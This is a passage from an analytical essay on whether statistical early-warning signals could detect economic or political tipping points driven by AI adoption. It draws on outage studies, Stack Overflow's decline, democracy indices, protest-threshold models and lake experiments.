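√((1 − 0.5²)/n + (1 − 0.8²)/n) = √(1.11/n)

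The difference of 0.3 is twice this when n is about 50. The analyst therefore needs 100 observations in total, which takes about 4 years with fortnightly data, 8 with monthly data or 25 with quarterly data.

Those figures are close to a minimum. With 50 observations per window, a real rise of this size would pass the two-standard-error test only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would require about 97 observations per window, or more than 7 years of fortnightly data in total.

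Sampling error makes a rise in autocorrelation much harder to detect, because the errors are unrelated from one observation to the next and so lower the measured autocorrelation. If sampling error accounts for half of the variance in both windows, measured autocorrelation rises from 0.25 to 0.40 instead of from 0.5 to 0.8. Detecting that rise at two standard errors takes about 450 observations per window, or 35 years of fortnightly data for the two windows together.

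Collecting data more often helps little when recovery is slow. If the autocorrelation is 0.5 in quarterly data, even continuous observation would only shorten the observation period needed from 25 years to about 17.

### Is AI a slow driver?

The statistics also assume that conditions barely change within a window. The research organisation METR tracks AI progress by the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at 9-fold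 a year, the price halves in less than four months.

If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold over the four years that the fortnightly test needs. To limit that growth to one doubling within a window, an analyst would have to fit 50 observations into four months, or one every two or three days. The test would then work only for something that recovers from disturbances within days. Trading volumes and website traffic may recover that quickly, but professional skills almost certainly don't.

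Task length may exaggerate how fast the pressure on the economy grows. The success rates that Mertens and colleagues measured rose much more gradually than task length, and firms take time to adopt what is available. If the relevant driver is the share of work for which AI is the cheaper choice, it could change slowly enough for some early-warning tests. Nobody knows which measure would determine a threshold, so the driver's speed is also unknown.

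A fast-changing driver also weakens the most obvious signal in Jolakoski and colleagues' model, the fall in ability itself. If K jumped to 9.98 overnight, average knowledge would eventually fall by about 50 points, but only by about 12 in the first five years. K could pass the fold during those years while test scores fell moderately. Similarly, when the driver rose over two years in Lambiotte's model of adoption, it was well past the fold before most people had switched.

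Fang and colleagues note that conventional early-warning signals often miss tipping caused by how fast conditions change, and they think machine learning is better suited to detecting it. That may be right for physical systems with good simulations to learn from, but models of an economy changed by AI are too doubtful to train on.

### Surveys, payrolls and usage logs

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about their use of AI every two weeks since September 2023, which makes its survey the most frequent official series. But in November 2025 it broadened the question from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function. The old question produced fewer than 60 observations and the new one has produced about two dozen, so the new series won't reach 100 observations until autumn 2029.

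Joining the two series would be a mistake. If the new wording raised the reported share by five percentage points, and the share otherwise fluctuated at random by half a point, a 50-observation window centred on the change would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.9, although the true value is zero. Each firm also answers only once every twelve weeks, so neighbouring observations come from different firms, which adds sampling error. The survey asks whether firms use AI, but judging by the models, it would be more useful to measure how well people work without it.

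Payroll records measure the consequences more directly. In the best-known study of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used monthly records from the payroll company ADP that begin in January 2021. The series has fewer than 70 observations, and fewer than two years of it precede ChatGPT. That period is a poor baseline because it included the rebound from the pandemic and a steep rise in interest rates. The members of a group aged 22 to 25 also change completely every four years, so if the group's employment recovers more slowly from a shock, the change in members may be the reason.

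*The Iceberg Index* (2025) also argues that official data miss much of the adjustment to AI, because it happens on freelance platforms and gig marketplaces that conventional reporting doesn't cover. By the time the adjustment appears in the statistics, states may be spending money on training for skills that AI has already displaced.

AI developers have the most detailed records, since they can see usage by the second. The public gets only snapshots, months apart, which can't be used to measure autocorrelation. Researchers with access to detailed records can do much more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The cumulative increase in code changes was 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Because each generation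 of tools brought a new level of activity, an analyst would have to treat each as a break in the series, and the stretches between breaks are short.

Usage logs also don't show whether a customer who leaves has moved to a rival service or stopped using AI, or how well that customer works without AI.

### When the AI goes down

An outage temporarily takes AI away from many people at once, for reasons mostly unrelated to them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Heavy demand can also bring a service down, so the timing isn't perfectly random. But outages resemble one another more than the government announcements and fuel shortages in the study of electric cars do.

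An analyst who knows when a disturbance such as an outage began can time the recovery directly instead of inferring it from a long series. If each outage gives the recovery time to within a factor of about 1.6, five early outages and five late ones would be enough to detect a doubling of the recovery time at two standard errors.

Financial researchers have already used outages in this way, though to measure something else. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, examined US share trading when ChatGPT was down. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that they found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average. The decline began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information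 rather than to place orders. Trading fell more in the shares of companies that had released news that day.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a 5.6% decline in trading by small investors, using data at five-minute intervals. The result held when outages shorter than half an hour were excluded, and a placebo test, which looks for the effect where there should be none, found nothing significant.

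These studies show that a two-hour failure measurably reduces trading in a large market. But they measured how far trading fell, and testing for slowing down requires measuring how long it took to return to normal, year after year.

Outages are too short to show how quickly people relearn skills, and that speed sets the return threshold in Lambiotte's model. In two hours, people can use whatever ability they have left, but they can't relearn anything. At best, the drop in performance at the start of an outage measures people's current unaided ability.

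Even that reading is uncertain, because many people just wait for the AI to come back. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or dropped them, and some accepted lower standards in their writing. All ten said that using AI had held back their skills, and one described himself as a developer who couldn't even catch a bug. But Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had reorganised their work around AI, rather than as a loss of skill.

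An analyst could partly distinguish people who waited for the AI from people who couldn't work without it by tracking output after the AI comes back. If a team completes 20 fewer tasks than usual during an outage and 18 more than usual over the next two days, the team had only postponed most of the missing work. If the extra work never appears, people may have been unable to do it or decided it wasn't worth doing.

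Longer interruptions are rare. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study developers on GitHub. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' total output, and only small negative effects on their routine work, such as debugging. The paper also concluded that AI can reduce less experienced developers' output on complex tasks. A similar ban now might have very different effects, and a monitoring system would need to compare such interruptions over time.

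Outages may become harder to use as a measure of dependence on AI as people gain alternatives. One participant in the diary study normally switched from ChatGPT to the rival service Grok when she wanted a second view. If more people do this, the effect of a ChatGPT outage could shrink every year while overall dependence on AI grows. Failures of shared infrastructure, like the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, can also take down ChatGPT along with many other online services, which makes it hard to tell which loss caused the disruption. Cheng and colleagues checked the news to make sure no other service had failed during the eight outages they studied.

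### A collapse that gave no notice

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is probably the clearest case so far of AI drawing people away from a shared institution. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) found that the site's combined number of questions and answers fell slowly from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it had fallen to 40,000, a drop that would have taken about three years at the earlier pace.

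To rule out other causes, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled poorly, and two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% on average, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. The decline has continued since. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that the monthly number of new questions has fallen by more than 99% from its peak of 207,204 in March 2014.

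There is no reason to expect that early-warning signals would have shown this coming. Critical slowing down requires a driver that moves gradually towards a threshold, and here the driver changed suddenly. Programmers in October 2022 couldn't react to a product that didn't exist yet, so the way the site recovered from ordinary fluctuations contained no information about ChatGPT.

The site may still have been fragile for older reasons. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg (2026) points out that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI. Fewer questions give experts less reason to visit, and slower answers then drive away the people who ask. If this feedback had been weakening the site for years, ChatGPT was an external shock like the hurricane at Lake Apopka, and critical slowing down could have revealed the fragility but not when the shock would come.

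Researchers could test this now with data from Stack Overflow. Unlike most economic series, it has about 360 weekly observations under nearly constant conditions, from the start of 2016 to the release of ChatGPT, and comparison sites with the same kind of data. An analyst could remove the steady decline, choose the window and alarm level in advance, and check whether autocorrelation rose on Stack Overflow but not on the mathematics sites. If it rose equally on all of them, the signal would have been unrelated to what happened after ChatGPT's release.

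The collapse also doesn't prove that a second stable state exists, because AI kept improving throughout, and no one is going to test whether programmers would come back if it were withdrawn worldwide.

Not every community lost questions, either. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with control communities, and its results rule out a decline of more than 3.4% in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Someone monitoring only Stack Overflow would have concluded that people had stopped asking each other for help.

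### What an average hides

What people ask has changed in ways that the total number of questions doesn't show. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted a sample of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic and intermediate questions declined mainly on topics that people had already discussed at length, where AI had the most text to learn from. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first, while more complex knowledge persists.

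A share can be as misleading as a total, though. Even if advanced questions rise from 15% to 54% of the total, their number falls if the total drops by more than 72%, and it dropped by much more than that. If questions were a little under half of the 60,000 weekly posts in 2022, and Python was typical of the whole site, people were asking about 4,000 advanced questions a week. In July 2026, 54% of the remaining questions would have been about 180 a week. The number of advanced questions therefore probably fell by more than 90%.

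Timing also matters, because someone who monitored only the novelty of questions would have seen an improvement in the first year of the site's near-total collapse. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of questions up to 2023, which found that questions combining topics in a new way rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT, or about 1,672 a month. By July 2026, the whole site received fewer questions a month than that increase alone.

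Averaging also weakens the early-warning statistics. Suppose an economy consists of ten equally noisy professions that don't influence each other, all with an autocorrelation of 0.5. If one profession starts to recover more slowly from shocks and its autocorrelation rises to 0.8, the autocorrelation of the national average rises only to about 0.56. Detecting this change in the average would take well over a thousand observations per window, compared with 50 in data from the affected profession alone.

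The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of group. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a 180% increase in code changes but only a 50% increase in the number of projects. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models a severe slump caused by rapid AI adoption, argues that output, productivity and company profits may be the wrong things to watch, because they can rise while the incomes that support spending fall. In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same level of adoption and the same average skill can end in opposite states, so even perfect data on both measures might not be enough.

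### A monitoring plan that could fail

A useful plan has to include predictions that could turn out wrong. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* takes a step toward this by listing developments that would largely refute its scenario by 2028, such as wages in exposed occupations growing at least as fast as the average. These conditions test whether a slump is coming, but a test for critical slowing down needs repeated disturbances. Natural outages are short and irregular, so an employer would have to create the disturbances deliberately.

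Suppose an insurer has 40 offices that rely heavily on AI to assess claims, and 40 that do the same work but use it little. Twice a year, each office works without AI for two weeks, on dates researchers choose at random. During those weeks, staff handle standard test cases along with their ordinary work, and graders who don't know which weeks were AI-free mark the results. For each office, the researchers record the score on the first day and how long staff take to regain most of the points they lost.

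The offices that use little AI show how much of any change comes from harder claims, staff turnover or a bad year. If researchers can measure each recovery time to within a factor of about 1.6, and offices don't differ too much in how they change, comparing the second year with the first would detect a lengthening of about 45% four times in five. Detecting even a much larger change in an aggregate series would take several more years of data, and conditions would have changed by then.

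People's willingness to take part may be the weakest point. METR (2026) had problems with selection and compliance in its experiments on developers' productivity, and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. One student in the diary study said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Volunteers are likely to be the people who depend on AI least, so the insurer would have to include whole offices. Taking the tests is also practice, which may preserve the skill they measure, so ten more offices that rely on AI should go untested until the end.

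Before the first test, the researchers would publish an alarm level and a prediction. The alarm level might be a recovery time at least 50% longer than in the first year, relative to the comparison offices, in two successive rounds. At the end of the third year, every office would work without AI for two months, and the prediction would be that the offices whose recovery had slowed the most would regain the least of their original performance.

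If the third of offices that had slowed the most did no worse than the third that had slowed the least, slower recovery would have failed as a warning. It would also be of little use if the first-day score predicted the outcome equally well. This is a real possibility, because in the model of Jolakoski and colleagues ability falls a long way before recovery slows. Employers could then stop timing recovery and test once or twice a year how well people do their jobs without AI.

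## Could a political threshold be detected before it is crossed?

The standard early-warning statistics probably couldn't detect a political threshold. The best measures of democracy appear only once a year, people who fear the government hide their opinions, and a government that no longer needs its citizens might look more stable than before. Researchers could learn more from how quickly governments comply with routine court rulings, but only while courts are still willing to rule against them.

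### A state that needs people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens influence the state partly because it depends on them. It needs their work and taxes, people to staff its offices and army, and a population that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. They also argue that the need for educated citizens and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

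AI would weaken citizens' influence over the state in several steps. As AI does more of the work, more tax revenue comes from AI profits and less from wages. The state also automates its own administration, policing and defence, both to save money and to keep up with rival states. It then has less to lose by ignoring its citizens or restricting their rights. Citizens who have lost influence find it harder to block further automation or to regain their rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to its citizens because it hardly needs to tax them.

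This process has a fold only if the loss of influence speeds up automation strongly enough. Suppose cheaper AI by itself would reduce citizens' influence by 10 percentage points. If automation then goes no further, the loss stops there, and it reverses if the state starts to need people again. If each lost point allows enough extra automation to remove another half point, the losses add up to 20 points (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), but the decline is still smooth and reversible. As with firms that automate, two stable states are possible only if, over some range, each lost point allows enough extra automation to remove more than one further point.

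Several of the steps probably can't create a threshold by themselves. The state's dependence on wage taxes should fall roughly in proportion to the share of work that AI does. Competition between states and savings from cheaper administration push automation forward whether or not citizens have influence, so they are part of the driver and could produce a steady decline in that influence.

Automating the police and army seems more likely to create a threshold. A government that relies on 100,000 police has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing a tenth of them with machines changes little, because the rest can still refuse. Once machines and a few loyal operators can hold the capital, refusal no longer matters, and the government can impose further automation that citizens would previously have blocked.

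Nobody seems to have measured how strong these links are. Oil states could provide a partial test, because oil revenue falls as well as rises. If citizens regained influence whenever their government had to tax them again, that would be evidence against hysteresis. But influence might respond slowly, and if it takes two generations, as in South Korea and Taiwan, a test for critical slowing down would need centuries of data.

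### Nothing serious

People also hide their political opinions, which makes a threshold harder to detect. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, collected evidence that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including some of their leaders. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion. Three days before the monarchy fell that February, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

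In Kuran's model, people have a private preference and a public one. Publicly supporting a side brings rewards, such as company and protection, that grow with the size of that side. People lose some integrity when they support a side they privately dislike. Those who hate the government may therefore support it in public until the opposition looks large enough. Like Granovetter's rioters, they have thresholds, but these depend on private opinion and on how each side treats its supporters.

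Kuran defined a country's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the jump that public opposition could make, minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start it. In three of his examples, the potential rises while public opposition stays at zero. In the first, no revolution is possible, so the potential is 0. In the second, private opinion has turned against the government. If people expected more than 50% to side with the opposition, its support would grow to 80%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the third, the opposition has also become better at rewarding its supporters. An expected share above 20% would now lead everyone to join, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

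Even an accurate secret ballot wouldn't be enough to predict a revolution in this model, because private discontent can prepare one but can't start it. Something else has to make opposition safer or more rewarding, or convince people that others are about to join. Kuran suggests that revolutionary leaders are unusually good at sensing a government's hidden weakness, but Khomeini told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

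### Two percent on the streets

A small example shows when fluctuations could reveal what people hide. Suppose 2% of a country's citizens protest every week whatever happens. Each of the others protests only when the previous week's turnout reached a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly over 50 percentage points. With thresholds from 30% to 80%, for instance, turnout stays at 2%, and a revolution would need a week with turnout above 59%.

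Now suppose people grow angrier and all the thresholds fall by 20 points, so that the lowest is 10%. Turnout is still 2%, but 18% would now be enough to start a revolution. The fluctuations don't reveal this either. If 5% happen to turn out one week, turnout returns to 2% the next, as it would have before the thresholds fell. The autocorrelation is zero until somebody's threshold is within the range of ordinary fluctuations. Kuran's first example has a similar gap, because everyone supports the government publicly when they expect little opposition.

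The fluctuations become informative if people are slightly unpredictable. In the model of Macy and Evtushenko, a person with threshold T joins at turnout L with probability

1/(1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

where both are percentages. Someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current turnout then has a 12% chance of joining anyway. The table applies this rule to everyone except the 2% who always protest.

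| Lowest threshold | Turnout that starts a revolution if people make no errors | Usual turnout with errors | Lag-1 autocorrelation with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 2.0% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 39% | 2.3% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 18% | 5.2% | 0.54 |
| 9% | 16% | 7.1% | 0.80 |

With errors, the quiet state disappears when the lowest threshold falls just below 9%, and almost everyone joins. Autocorrelation rises before that, but turnout has more than doubled by the time the rise is obvious. A government might still dismiss a turnout of 5%, so autocorrelation would add useful information to the head count. An analyst with accurate weekly counts would need two windows of about 30 weeks each to tell an autocorrelation of 0.06 from one of 0.54, and the thresholds would have to stay nearly constant within each window.

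AI may raise thresholds instead of lowering them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and shut down unrest, which would make protest riskier and less likely to succeed. In the example without errors, once the lowest threshold rises above 50%, no turnout can sustain itself and citizens have lost revolution as a last resort, but turnout is 2% both before and after. With errors, autocorrelation falls as thresholds rise, which an analyst would interpret as growing resilience.

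That reading would be correct about the quiet state, which is becoming more stable. But critical slowing down can show only that a system's current state is weakening, so it can't detect the disappearance of a state the country wasn't in.

### One observation a year

Much of the research on democratic decline uses the electoral democracy index from V-Dem, a project that draws on more than 4,000 country experts. The index has one value per country per year, so collecting the minimum of 100 observations from the previous section would take a century, and few countries keep the same institutions and electorate for that long.

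Expert ratings can also be unreliable. Croissant and Lott (2024), in *Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century*, acknowledge that coders may be biased or disagree with one another, though they argue that more objective data miss much of what makes a country democratic. They also had to interpolate some data on political parties for the years between elections, and interpolation can create autocorrelation. If elections take place every four years and their results are unrelated, drawing straight lines between the results produces an annual series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.91.

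A slow decline also shows up late in annual data. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset of "autocratization" episodes, which are substantial and sustained losses of democratic quality. An episode begins when a country's score on a 0-to-1 democracy index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. If a country loses 0.02 a year, researchers can't confirm the episode for five years.

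Weekly polls would supply 100 observations in two years, but sampling error would hide most of the signal. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If real opinion typically varies by one point around its average, sampling error makes up about 70% of the variance in the polls, and a true autocorrelation of 0.8 appears as 0.23. Three-day rolling averages inflate autocorrelation because neighbouring values share two thirds of their interviews. It would be 0.67 even if opinion didn't persist at all. If Kuran is right, people who are afraid will also give pollsters the same opinions they express in public.

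Protest counts and online posts are available daily, but they also reflect what journalists and users pay attention to. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) warns that the autocorrelation of tweets can rise simply because a holiday or a scheduled event is approaching. An election campaign could do the same, as could a paid campaign that repeats one message for weeks. Censorship may have the opposite effect. If censors delete critical posts whenever there are too many, they cut off the largest and longest surges. Variance and apparent recovery time then fall, and the government seems more resilient than it is.

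### Democracies that turn back

The historical record might at least show whether democracies behave as if they had two stable states. Boese and colleagues found 96 episodes of autocratization in democracies between 1900 and 2019. A democracy that wasn't already declining had about a 2% chance of starting to decline in any given year. But of the 84 episodes that had ended, only 19 (23%) stopped short of a breakdown into autocracy.

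The definition of an episode produces part of the pattern that makes a political system look bistable, in which it usually stays where it is but rarely recovers once it has fallen far enough. A democracy that loses 0.05 and quickly recovers never enters the list of episodes, so the list contains only declines that had already gone a long way. Countries with weak institutions may also be more likely both to start declining and to continue, even without a threshold. And if the leader who caused the decline is still in power, the failure to recover isn't evidence of hysteresis, because the cause hasn't gone away.

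Other counts differ on how often democracies recover. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, found 25 countries where elected governments had gradually eroded democracy since 1990. Only four had regained their original level, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Croissant and Lott counted 77 episodes that were active after 2000, and in 29 democracy returned to its old level or rose above it.

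The difference could mean that gradual erosion, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, is harder to reverse than a sudden loss. Somer and McCoy excluded rapid declines, such as those that follow coups, while Croissant and Lott did not. This is only a possibility, because the two studies also used different democracy indices and definitions of recovery, and many of the declines were still under way.

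### Nine indicators of resilience

Political scientists compare many countries to find out what protects democracies, because each country's own record is too short. Boese and colleagues studied separately whether democracies avoided starting to decline and whether they avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. Democracies with courts that constrained the government, and those with longer and stronger democratic histories, were more likely to avoid both. Richer countries were less likely to start declining, but wealth made no clear difference afterwards. Having democratic neighbours was associated only with avoiding breakdown.

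Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims. Leaders who want to escape democratic control often weaken the courts early, so weak courts may be part of a decline that has already started. The researchers used the previous year's values to reduce this problem, but a slow takeover of the courts can take much longer than a year.

Croissant and Lott combined nine indicators into an index of resilience capacity. They grouped the indicators into four scores, for institutions, political parties, civil society and citizens' trust, and calculated

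capacity = ½ × (average of the four scores) + ½ × (product of the four scores)

Because of the product, one very weak area lowers capacity by a larger percentage than it lowers the average. If all four scores are 0.7, capacity is 0.47. If one of them falls to 0.2, the average drops by 18% but capacity drops by 32%, to 0.32.

In data on 94 democracies since 2000, higher capacity went with a lower risk of decline. At a capacity of 0.2, the level of Madagascar in 2005, the estimated risk that a decline would start was about 5% a year, but this estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 2% to 22%). At 0.6, the level of Finland in the 2010s, the estimated risk was 0.2% a year. Higher capacity also went with a lower risk of breakdown during a decline, but it didn't indicate which countries would recover. Average capacity a year before the decline began was 0.308 in countries whose democracy later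 broke down and 0.305 in countries that later returned to their old level of democracy.

The index can also be slow to reflect change. One of its indicators is a country's accumulated democratic experience, which fades by 2.5% a year. If a country had long scored 0.9 for democracy and then fell to 0.3, this indicator would drop by only about 8% in five years.

For AI, a bigger problem is that none of the nine indicators measures how much the state depends on its people. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue even as they become less meaningful, and public services might improve. Trust in government could then rise, and the index with it, while citizens lost influence. Researchers could track this dependence more directly, for example through the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or the number of people who would have to refuse a government order for it to fail. These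 figures wouldn't locate a threshold, but they would be less likely to make a loss of influence look like an improvement.

Indices of this kind also measure formal institutions better than they measure people's expectations of one another. Karoline Wiesner and colleagues argued in 2018, from a complex-systems perspective, that a democracy's stability depends on norms, conventions and expectations as well as laws. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests Kuran's model with simulated individuals, also treats institutions as stable sets of expectations. Officials obey a court partly because they expect other officials to obey it. If that expectation failed, the court could lose its authority within days, even though its legal powers had not changed.

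### Timing the return to normal

Researchers would avoid some of these problems by timing how long a country takes to recover from a specific shock. If a government defies a court or a candidate rejects an election result, researchers know when the shock began, as they do when an AI service fails.

Major crises are a poor basis for judging whether a country's recovery is slowing, because most countries have too few of them and each is different. In 1997, Mali's Constitutional Court annulled a parliamentary election because of widespread irregularities and ordered a new one. The country then became more democratic for several years, and by 2012 it seemed ready for its third peaceful transfer of power. A military coup ended its democracy that March. Its recovery from the earlier crisis was real but was little help in predicting the coup 15 years later. South Korea also recovered from a decline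 that began in 2008, but another began in 2019, according to Croissant and Lott.

People at the time may not even agree that a shock has occurred. Somer and McCoy describe Türkiye's 2010 referendum, in which the government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most were uncontroversial reforms that extended rights, but several made it possible to fill the judiciary with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy voted for the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes", while others warned that the damage could be irreversible. A researcher recording constitutional crises at the time might well have classified the referendum as a reform and left it out.

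Routine court orders would be a better source of data. In many countries, courts rule against government agencies hundreds of times a year, on matters such as benefits, permits and access to documents. A researcher could record how long each agency takes to comply and compare similar cases over time. If compliance times typically vary by a factor of three, about 20 early cases and 20 late ones would be enough to detect a doubling in compliance time at two standard errors. That is feasible within a year or two, and the researcher could also check whether delays grew first in the agencies that had automated the most.

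The speed at which a government complies with court orders would measure how far it respects its courts, which is only part of citizens' influence over it. Compliance could also get faster after a government fills the courts with loyalists, because they would seldom rule against it and it could promptly obey the few orders that remained. A researcher would therefore also have to record how often people sue the government and how often they win. If compliance gets faster while victories against the government become rare, the courts have probably lost their independence.

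## Would a warning leave enough time to act?

Whether a warning leaves enough time depends mostly on how fast people can reverse the driver. A research team that controlled the nutrients entering a lake acted in time with about two weeks' notice, but restoring a lake's shoreline can take decades. In the AI models, reversing the driver would mean making AI more expensive or less accurate for a whole profession, and a government is unlikely to do that in two weeks.

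### The lake that turned back

*Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017) describes a later experiment at Peter Lake in which Michael Pace and colleagues decided in advance what would count as a warning and how they would respond. They gradually enriched the lake with nutrients, as runoff from farms or a city might. They left a second lake alone and kept enriching a third regardless of any warning. Each day they compared Peter Lake's fluctuations with the baseline set by the untouched lake, and they would stop adding nutrients to Peter Lake if the difference exceeded a preset limit.

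The system gave a warning more than two weeks before a bloom. The researchers then stopped enriching the lake, and the algae soon declined to roughly the level of the untouched lake. A large bloom formed in another lake they kept enriching, so a change in the weather is less likely to have caused the decline.

This is the best evidence that people can act on a warning in time, but it was an unusually easy case because the people watching the data controlled the only driver. Even after farmers stop spreading fertiliser, soil and lake mud may go on releasing phosphorus into a lake for years. Pace said such warnings can help managers who can quickly cut nutrients or treat the algae, but that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

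The lake may also never have crossed a fold. If it recovered as soon as the nutrient additions stopped, it either had only one stable state or was still in the clear state's basin of attraction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone can rescue a lake that has already tipped.

The notice can also be much shorter than two weeks. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reported blooms in five of six lake-years (a lake-year is one lake observed for one year), with warnings from 1 to 61 days ahead. A one-day warning would help only someone who could cut off the nutrients that same day.

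### Anglers and shorelines

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, compared a fast remedy with a slow one in a model of a lake fishery. The model came out of a series of whole-lake experiments, according to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*. Adult predatory fish, such as bass, eat smaller fish, which eat young bass. Plentiful adults keep the small fish scarce, so their own young survive. If the adults become too few, the small fish multiply and eat so many young bass that the bass population can't recover.

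Either angling or building along the shore can cause this shift. Managers can restrict angling at once, but they can undo the effects of building only gradually. Fallen trees in shallow water give young fish shelter, and a cleared shore needs decades to grow and drop new ones.

In the model, managers could still avert a shift driven by angling after it had begun, but they had to act long before one driven by shoreline development. Environmental Research Web (2009), a news site, reported that they had to act 45 years or more before the shift.

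The warning signals did not come early enough for the slow remedy. They rose strongly only once the shift had begun, which was often too late. Biggs and colleagues therefore recommended looking for a critical level of an indicator instead of a rise, and proposed an indicator based on the balance between slow and fast fluctuations. Looking for a level could save time, because establishing a trend takes years. But someone has to know the critical level beforehand, from a good model or from earlier collapses of similar lakes.

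Contamin and Ellison (2009) found that the choice of statistic can improve the warning somewhat. Of the six indicators they tested in a model of lake eutrophication, the one based on fast fluctuations gave the best advance warning, even with incomplete information about the drivers. In practice, however, fishery managers have historically detected the collapse of fish stocks only after irreversible damage, according to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*.

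Reversing reliance on AI can require both a fast remedy and a slow one. A hospital can switch off its diagnostic software in an afternoon, much as a manager can quickly close a fishery. But if its doctors can no longer do the work unaided, the hospital also has to retrain them, which is slow, like restoring a shoreline. Switching off the AI is a usable remedy only while people keep enough skill to work without it.

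### Over the threshold and back

Even after the driver crosses a fold, there may still be time to reverse it. Just past the fold in the cubic model, the old stable state no longer exists, but the system moves away slowly at first. When the driver a is 0.01 above the fold, x initially changes by only 0.01 per unit of time. If a falls back below the fold, the old stable state reappears, along with the unstable state that marks the edge of its basin. The system returns to the old state if it hasn't yet passed that edge.

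In 2019, Paul Ritchie and colleagues derived a simple limit for such overshoots. Let R be the largest amount by which the driver exceeds the threshold, and T the time it spends above it. For a small overshoot, the system escapes the shift if

R × T² < C

where C is a constant that depends on the system. For the cubic model, and a driver that rises and falls in a smooth arc, C is about 2.3.

If a peaks at 0.01 above the fold, it can therefore stay above the fold for about 15 units of time. If it stays twice as long, the permitted peak falls to a quarter of that, or 0.0025. Doubling the peak to 0.02 shortens the permitted time by only about 30%, to 11 units. People who respond slowly have to keep the overshoot very small.

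The same mathematics shows how long people can wait before they act. Suppose a rises by 0.001 per unit of time until someone intervenes.

| What the intervention does | Latest time to start it |
|---|---|
| Lowers a as fast as it rose | 8.5 units after the fold |
| Lowers a at a tenth of that speed | 3 units after the fold |
| Has no effect for 20 units, then lowers a as fast as it rose | 11.5 units before the fold |

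The last row resembles the shoreline in the fishery model. It also describes most legislation, because a law takes time to pass and more time to change what people do.

If the driver, *a*, rises and falls eight times as fast, the wait of 8.5 units in the first row shrinks by only half. If the system reacts eight times as slowly to the same driver, people have four times as long to start reversing the driver. By this reasoning, knowledge that builds up over generations would allow a longer overshoot than a skill that people lose in weeks.

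These limits leave out random shocks, which can make a system tip earlier. People would also struggle to recognize this grace period, because the visible state would have hardly changed.

### Sixteen weeks of cheap AI

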